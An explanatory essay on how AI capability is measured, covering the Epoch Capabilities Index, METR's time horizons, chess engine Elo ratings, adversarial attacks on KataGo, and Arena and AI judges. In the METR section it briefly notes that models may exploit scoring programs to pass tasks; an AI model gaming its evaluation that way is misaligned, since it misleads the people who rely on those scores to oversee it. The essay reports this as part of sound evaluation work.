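The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is about four months of progress.

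Small differences need more caution because published scores change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* earlier reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below its November score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score can shift even when its own results haven't changed, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. The new method or new results for GPT-6 Astra may also have contributed.

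AI laboratories, whose models such an index measures, also have an interest in it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the original study, and researchers from its safety and alignment team helped write it. One use they explored was giving early warning that AI progress had sped up, which could happen if AI began to automate AI research.

To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. When every model sped up and the scores contained a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations with no change in speed, so a laboratory could treat a detection as a reason to investigate but not as proof. In real data, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in about April 2024, just short of the researchers'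 threshold of a doubling.

A second use is to estimate how quickly better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year. This figure is very uncertain, as estimates from three families of Meta's Llama models range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

Laboratories also influence the index through the benchmarks they train for and the scores they publish. Ho and colleagues compared models' capabilities on recent benchmarks that laboratories had reported with those on recent benchmarks that no laboratory had. Capabilities were higher on the reported benchmarks by two to three months' worth of progress, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

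### When one ability is not enough

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose one for simplicity. Their method still predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This pattern matches the Claudiness that Epoch AI found in its component analysis.

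If models have different strengths, their ranking depends on which benchmarks are in the index. Suppose model P has an ability of 160 in mathematics and 140 in programming, and model Q has 145 and 152. If every benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, P scores 73% in mathematics and 27% in programming, while Q scores 38% and 55%. The table shows the single capability that would produce each model's average score.

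| Benchmarks in the index | Model P | Model Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mathematics, 1 programming | 155 | 147 | P |
| 2 mathematics, 2 programming | 150 | 149 | P |
| 1 mathematics, 3 programming | 145 | 150 | Q |

Neither model has changed, and every score is exact. The ranking would be safe only if one model were better at both skills.

In a real case that Lee reports, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on an index made only from software engineering benchmarks. With enough extra programming benchmarks in the general index, Fable 5.1 would have led. Astra's mathematics score was a record 170. Epoch AI puts the software engineering and mathematics indexes on the general scale, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model did as well in mathematics as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to.

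The research firm SemiAnalysis chose a different mix for its GDPx benchmark, which has 206 tasks from fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. An index with more programming tasks could rank it lower.

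Such reversals happen more often when the skills correlate less strongly. If scores on two benchmarks follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the chance that the benchmarks rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. At a correlation of 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, this chance is 21%. At 0.43, the figure for Krakauer's last four models, it would be 36%. Models that are close overall will swap places more often than randomly chosen ones, and these are usually the models people want to compare.

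The weight of each skill depends partly on how benchmark makers happen to group their questions. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without any new answers from models. They suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

The overall trend depends much less on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median estimate was 0.54 raw units a year, compared with 0.55 using every benchmark, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Random removal doesn't test what would happen if nearly all benchmarks favoured the same skill, because the remaining ones would favour it too.

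### An index with four axes

A single scale works even less well when it includes people alongside AI models, because no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do badly on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, less than the 25% expected from guessing, but science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI.

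In September 2026, researchers at an AI policy lab published a version of the index with four abilities for each test-taker. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities. The statistical model adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and uses an S-shaped curve, with a floor for lucky guesses, to convert the result into a score. The researchers included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models.

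They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. The last column shows where the best AI models stood at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
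| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which use long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ | Unknown |

The models' lead on the science axis partly reflects how much they know. On the chemistry part of the hazardous-knowledge test, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%. Few chemists know every branch of chemistry. On the Legacy QA axis, people appear to be ahead only because nobody has run its most typical benchmarks on recent models.

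The four-axis version predicts scores much better than the single-axis version. The researchers hid each score in turn, predicted it from the rest, and took the logarithm of the probability that the prediction assigned to the true value. Summed over all the scores they could compare reliably, the total was about 1,000 higher for the four-axis version, with a standard error of 33. The single-axis version had to fit both people and AI models on all the benchmarks, including the puzzles that people find easy. Much of the gain may therefore come from differences between people and AI, so it doesn't show how many axes are needed for AI models alone.

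The main weakness is a lack of data. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the researchers fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

They added two assumptions to get a stable answer. The first fixed the order of some of the human groups, so that, for instance, an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. This was not enough by itself. The second was a mild assumption that each new release in a family of models is better than the one before, unless its scores show otherwise. With both, all ten runs agreed on the axes. The assumptions account for only about a tenth of the improvement in prediction over the single axis, so the data do support extra axes, but identifying those axes required assumptions from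 outside the data.

Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently and fitted the scores equally well. In those four, the human groups were much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on the fluid one. The best AI models kept their positions, but with the human groups placed this way, the models would soon pass every group at agentic work and still had lower fluid intelligence than average people. Testing more people on agentic tasks would do the most to settle the disagreement, since the human positions on that axis are based on only a few measurements.

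The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, like the bottleneck in process overlap theory. That version did not converge, which may reflect the sparse data more than anything about AI models.

### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. One critic argued in August 2026 that even the claim of linearity is unfounded, and that no existing measure of AI ability has meaningful intervals. On this view, the index can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

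On an S-shaped logistic curve, going from 95% to 99% takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 84%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which going from 50% to 84% takes more than eight times as large a gain as going from 95% to 99%. The curve explained 86.4% of the variance in scores and the line 86.8%, almost the same, so the data don't require the curve.

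The critic considers this a fairly small problem in practice, because the broad picture would look similar with either shape. The larger problem is the index's assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scale can be stretched almost arbitrarily. For example, we could replace every capability C with 2 to the power of (C − 130)/20 and adjust each benchmark's curve to compensate. Every predicted score and the order of the models would stay the same, but the gaps between them would change.

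| Model | Published ECI | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 4.6 |

The step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times as large as the previous step on the published scale, and 2.6 times as large on the stretched scale. A steady gain of 14 ECI points a year would also look like acceleration on the stretched scale, with each year's gain about 1.6 times the last.

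Better benchmarks would solve only part of this. A benchmark's slope determines how much each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success, and slopes differ between benchmarks. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even if the slopes were equal, the critic argues, the intervals would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions, which need not rise in step with skill at the work those questions represent.

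The same critic doubts that the faster progress since 2024 is entirely real. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks that suit them, in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If models gained 10 points a year in reasoning and 4 in everything else, an index that weighted the two equally would rise by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raised the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index would rise by 9.4 points a year, even though the models were improving no faster. Consistent with this, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and WeirdML alone shows no acceleration.

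This second argument is needed to explain the change in 2024, because stretching the scale smoothly can't produce a sudden change of pace. If progress jumps from 6 to 14 points a year at some moment, any smooth stretching multiplies both rates by the same factor at that moment, so their ratio stays the same. Smooth stretching can, however, create or remove a gradual acceleration, and new models arrive too irregularly, with scores too noisy, for analysts to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one with confidence. A fairer test would follow progress on a fixed set of benchmarks that covers both periods and is hard enough that the best models don't reach the maximum score.

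Many useful comparisons depend only on the order of the models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching the scale would not change either figure, or how long one group of models takes to catch up with another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that on cybersecurity the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

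We can also compare how fast two developers progress over the same part of the scale, even if its intervals aren't meaningful. A developer that goes from 150 to 160 in six months has moved faster than one that takes a year, however the points in between are spaced. Ho and colleagues used the same approach to estimate training efficiency. They looked for later models that matched the capability of earlier ones with less computing power, and found that the computing power needed typically fell about tenfold a year. Because such matches are rare, the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

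All these comparisons depend on which benchmarks are included, and none shows whether a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

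## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

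### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, took people three seconds. Working out the rules for converting data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, took 56 minutes. One eight-hour task required a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

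To get these times, the researchers used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timed attempts and estimated the length themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

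chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is the item response curve, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, but METR bases it on how long people take to do the task.

Suppose a model has these results:

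| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 8 hours | 14% | −1.8 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. They fall by 1.2 each time task length quadruples, or 0.6 each time it doubles. They reach zero, which means a 50% chance of success, halfway between 30 minutes and 2 hours on the logarithmic scale, so the model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which this model reaches at 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

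On the same line, the 99% horizon would be 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

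Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds and that o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### Running out of long tasks

Measuring a horizon well requires a suite with enough tasks on both sides of it. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. The analyst has to extend the curve until it reaches 50%, and the answer depends heavily on the slope. The horizon is 27 hours if the log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time task length doubles, but 88 hours if they fall by 0.4.

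METR ran into this problem in February 2026, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even an enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Days later, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the estimate at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses, which makes the estimates even noisier.

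The bottom of the new interval was about the same as Cotra's figure for the previous model, Opus 4.5, but the two models are less likely to be equal than this suggests. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. We can therefore be more confident about which of two models is ahead than about either one's horizon. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

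### The January 2026 revision

In its enlarged suite of January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The suite had 228 tasks, 155 of them from the original 170, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, though none of the models had changed. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6. This added 1.3 and 1.8 doublings to the estimated progress between their releases and GPT-5's, which made the whole trend look faster.

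The GPT-4 estimates may have moved so much partly because human time is a poor guide to difficulty at that end of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon, about four minutes, falls in this range. Because a straight line can't fit the flat stretch, adding tasks elsewhere on the scale can tilt the line and shift the point where it crosses 50%. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the curve gave estimates outside METR's original confidence intervals.

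The flat stretch also means that equal ratios of task length do not represent equal progress. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track overall ability on its tasks well, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

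### The November 2026 report

METR's next update came in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

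The best models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. They are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

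These results show that AI models and people have different relative strengths, but a weakness that all models share would not reduce the general factor among them.

If the current pace continued, the best horizon would go from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a month was mid-2029, or 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming that difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way. For tasks longer than about a day, it could rise steeply or hardly at all, and another tenfold increase in the horizon would then mean something different from the last one.

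### The cost of human times

To keep measuring models this way as they improve, METR needs ever longer tasks and people to do them. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, so 50 tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours of work, more than three times the total for the original study. If each task took a month, the total would be 33,400 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. Each doubling in task length doubles the work and, at the current pace of AI progress, keeps the suite useful for less than four more months.

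Joining short tasks together would not make a long task by METR's measure. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what the person learned from the earlier ones.

People also often fail. In the two suites that contained the longer tasks, only 286 of the 558 timed attempts succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its averages. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and two others give up after 12. The recorded time is 6 hours, though half the people would have needed more than 12. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

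If too few people finish a task, METR has no reliable time to record. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the times for 29% of the 228 tasks, for reasons like this. An expert can reasonably estimate the time for a task that someone could finish in a few weeks. But there is no human time to estimate for a task that no person could ever finish, so a model gets no credit on this scale for completing it. Evaluators would need a measure without a human baseline.

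These problems affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time, however. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

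### Whose time, and at what work

How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it did. METR says that its times are for someone with little background knowledge, such as a new employee or a freelancer, and that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day.

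A horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to other work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI models struggle with some simple spatial reasoning, yet quickly do other things that would take people an extremely long time. When METR tried its method on video understanding, the time a task takes people was only weakly related to AI success. METR does not present its figure as a measure of general ability. It has found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

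Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. The METR-scale horizons are extrapolated from models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

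Much of the gap could come from the difference between contractors and insiders, if the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would take. Naam's figures are a good reason not to use a METR horizon to forecast how much research AI can take over, but they are weaker evidence that METR has mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

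METR's programs check whether a solution works, but a person might still reject one that passes. According to a study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

Stricter marking can greatly shorten a horizon. Suppose reviewers reject a quarter of the successful attempts by the model with the 60-minute horizon, at every task length. Its horizon then falls to 27 minutes, the length at which its success rate drops from 67% under automatic marking to 50%. If reviewers reject half of its successes, it has no 50% horizon, because its success rate is below 50% even on the shortest tasks. A fair comparison would hold people to the same standard. They would need longer to produce acceptable work, so the tasks would count as longer, which would offset part of the fall.

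METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also looks for runs in which a model may have exploited the scoring program, and several people review these runs before METR publishes a result.

The main defence of the trend comes from Kwa and colleagues, who rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The comparison includes no models after early 2025. Since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, later models may have improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

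## Rating systems against each other

METR's time horizon depends on people who can finish the tasks, and most benchmarks depend on people who know the answers. A chess rating requires only opponents and rules that decide who won. Chess engines passed the best human players long ago, and testers still rank them by having them play one another.

### The Elo formula

Most of these ratings use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human chess players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The formula gives a player's expected average score against an opponent:

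expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A player who is 100 rating points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64 per game, or 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 200 rating points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This formula is the item response curve with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and the same slope for every opponent.

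After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiplier is 20, the favourite in this example gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss. Engine testers usually fit all ratings at once to a full table of results.

The scale has no fixed maximum because the opponents improve along with the players. If the best engine has a rating of 3900 and a new one scores 64% against it, the new engine gets 4000. The next engine to score 64% against that one gets 4100.

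Only differences between ratings matter, so each rating list has its own zero point. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces, and at 3829 in another shuffled variant. The tester Stefan Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, rates it at 3875 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings no longer have a realistic human equivalent.

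### How draws hide differences between engines

Pohl has each engine play 3,000 games against the latest official Stockfish, a test that takes five days. In November 2026 the latest version was Stockfish 19, rated 3905. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored 36.9% against it and was rated 94 points lower. More than three years of progress is therefore easy to measure, even among programs far stronger than any human, but only because Pohl chooses the opening positions carefully.

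The strongest engines draw about nine in ten games against each other from ordinary openings. Lichess, a chess website, uses a base draw rate of 60% for human players rated 2600. With 90% draws, even an engine that won all the remaining games would score only 55%, which the rating formula converts to a lead of 35 points. The formula has no maximum rating, but there may be one in practice if perfect play leads to a draw. A perfect engine could then gain points only from its opponents' mistakes, and the best opponents make fewer and fewer of them.

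The remedy is to start games from positions where White is already clearly better. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. A slightly stronger engine may win with White and hold a draw with Black, scoring 1½ to ½ over the two games. Black rarely wins from these positions, with only 39 wins in the 27,000 games behind Pohl's list.

In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl describes how he made one collection of openings. He took games between people rated at least 2200, cut them off after six or eight moves, and had an engine evaluate each position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days. He then tested the openings in 1,000-game matches between the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1. White's advantage is measured in units of roughly one pawn.

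| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, first set | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 78 | 911 | 11 | 24 |
| White ahead by 0.85–0.94, six moves | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 |
| White ahead by 0.85–0.94, eight moves | 347 | 537 | 116 | 82 |
| White ahead by 1.05–1.14, eight moves | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 |

With the same engines, Stockfish's lead grew from about 20 points to more than 80 as the draw rate fell from 91% to about 55%. Results also vary more from game to game when there are fewer draws, so the gain in precision is smaller than the gain in points. Assuming the games are independent, it would take roughly three to six times as many games from balanced openings to establish Stockfish's lead with the same confidence.

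Among games that had a winner, Stockfish was no more dominant with unbalanced openings than with balanced ones. It won 76% of them in the first two unbalanced sets and 82% in the two balanced sets. Some testers therefore rate engines on wins and losses alone, a method called WILO in the forum discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* But with balanced openings, this discards nine-tenths of the games.

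The bottom row of the table shows what happens when White's advantage is too large. Both engines win with White, so the pair ends 1–1, which is no more informative than two draws. Pohl recommends choosing openings that keep the draw rate between about 45% and 60%. In 2022, Kappe warned in *UHO Draw Death?* that the top engines were splitting more and more pairs in this way. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* reports a match between two copies of one engine, one of which could search twice as many positions per move. About a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that even this copy could not win the pair.

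Unbalanced openings also change what the rating measures. When Stockfish's developers adopted them for testing new versions, Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected draws to fall from about 90% to 50%. He quotes a comment that the change would slightly favour versions that do well in sharp positions. Larry Kaufman, who works on the rival engine Komodo, wrote in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* that if only some testers on a shared list use unbalanced openings, a top engine's rating will depend on how many of its games came from each group.

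### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Draws make a rating less precise, but a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, makes a single rating wrong however many games they play. If each player scores 64% against the next, all three average 50% and get the same rating, so the formula predicts 50% for every match. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

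Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy have many cycles among middling players and few among the best and worst. If we draw skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, the result looks like a spinning top. To test this, they used eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards:

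1. They created about 1,000 artificial players per game by varying how far ahead a search program looked. Some of the players tried to lose.
2. They made a table of how every player did against every other.
3. They found the mix of players that no single player could beat on average, and put the players in that mix into the first cluster.
4. They removed those players and repeated the step until none were left.

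In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves fall into one cluster, because the only unbeatable mix uses all of them. In a game without cycles or ties, every cluster has one member. In all eight board games, the clusters were largest among players of middling skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest. The same pattern appeared among 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the AlphaStar result partly reflects how the program was trained, since each new player learned to beat the earlier ones.

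Human players seem to follow the pattern too. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling at middle ratings. But the pattern doesn't hold in Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The clusters in Blotto keep growing with skill, because a strong player has to mix more and more strategies to stay unpredictable.

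If this holds for larger games, a single rating describes the strongest players better than average ones, which is the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts for g. However, "strongest" here means close to perfect play. A program that searches nine moves ahead in tic-tac-toe reaches the end of the game, and players who never lose cannot form a cycle. Nobody knows how far today's best programs are from perfect play in full-size Go or chess, so they may still be in the wide part of the spinning top.

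The Go program KataGo has a serious weakness that its high rating doesn't reveal. It plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. This worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Top professionals would presumably beat him at ordinary Go, and KataGo would beat them, so the three form a cycle.

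Training against the attack helped only partly. KataGo's developer added examples of it to the training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attack of the same kind that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. On those games alone, the Elo formula would rate the attacker 108 points above KataGo. KataGo then received more defensive training, but another variant of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version.

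Ordinary rating games would not have revealed this weakness, because opponents play to win in general and do not search for flaws in one particular program. The same is true of the artificial players that Czarnecki and colleagues used. A rating averages a program's results against the opponents it happened to meet, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do against someone who studies it.

### When a judge picks the winner

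The rules of chess determine who won, however strong the players are, but when two language models answer the same request, somebody has to judge which answer is better. The best-known ranking based on such judgments comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. In November 2026, its ranking for everyday chat covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index earlier that month, but on Arena it had 1,502 points, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the beginning of the year.

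A 25-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time. Everyday requests may be too easy to show the differences between strong models, or voters may value things that harder benchmarks don't measure. Voters may also fail to recognize the better answer.

That last possibility puts a ceiling on the ratings. Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability a, and one model's answer is always better. That model wins a share a of the votes, so its lead cannot exceed

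400 × log₁₀(a / (1 − a))

The next table applies this to accuracy figures from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI judges on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | Largest possible rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 100 |
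| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 161 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 361 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 452 |

With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, a model that was always right would be rated only 100 points above one that was always wrong. Unlike in chess, adding a stronger competitor would not raise this limit.

Judges are likely to be less accurate than this on the answers that matter most for ranking superhuman systems. People could check the JudgeBench answers, but an answer beyond the judge's own ability is harder to assess. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence of this. A model's accuracy as a judge was 15.5 percentage points lower on questions where it could not improve a faulty answer without help than on questions where it could.

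Small judges do especially badly without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had them mark 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, of which 20.4% were correct. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and marked 62.1% of all answers as correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 78% of the right answers, so at the same rates it would give a perfect model a score of 78% and a model that got everything wrong a score of 58%.

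Random mistakes by a judge pull the ratings closer together but don't change their order, and more votes can make up for them. Detecting a small difference between two models takes about 13 times as many comparisons with a judge that is right 64% of the time as with a perfect one. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong thing, more votes only make the wrong ranking more precise.

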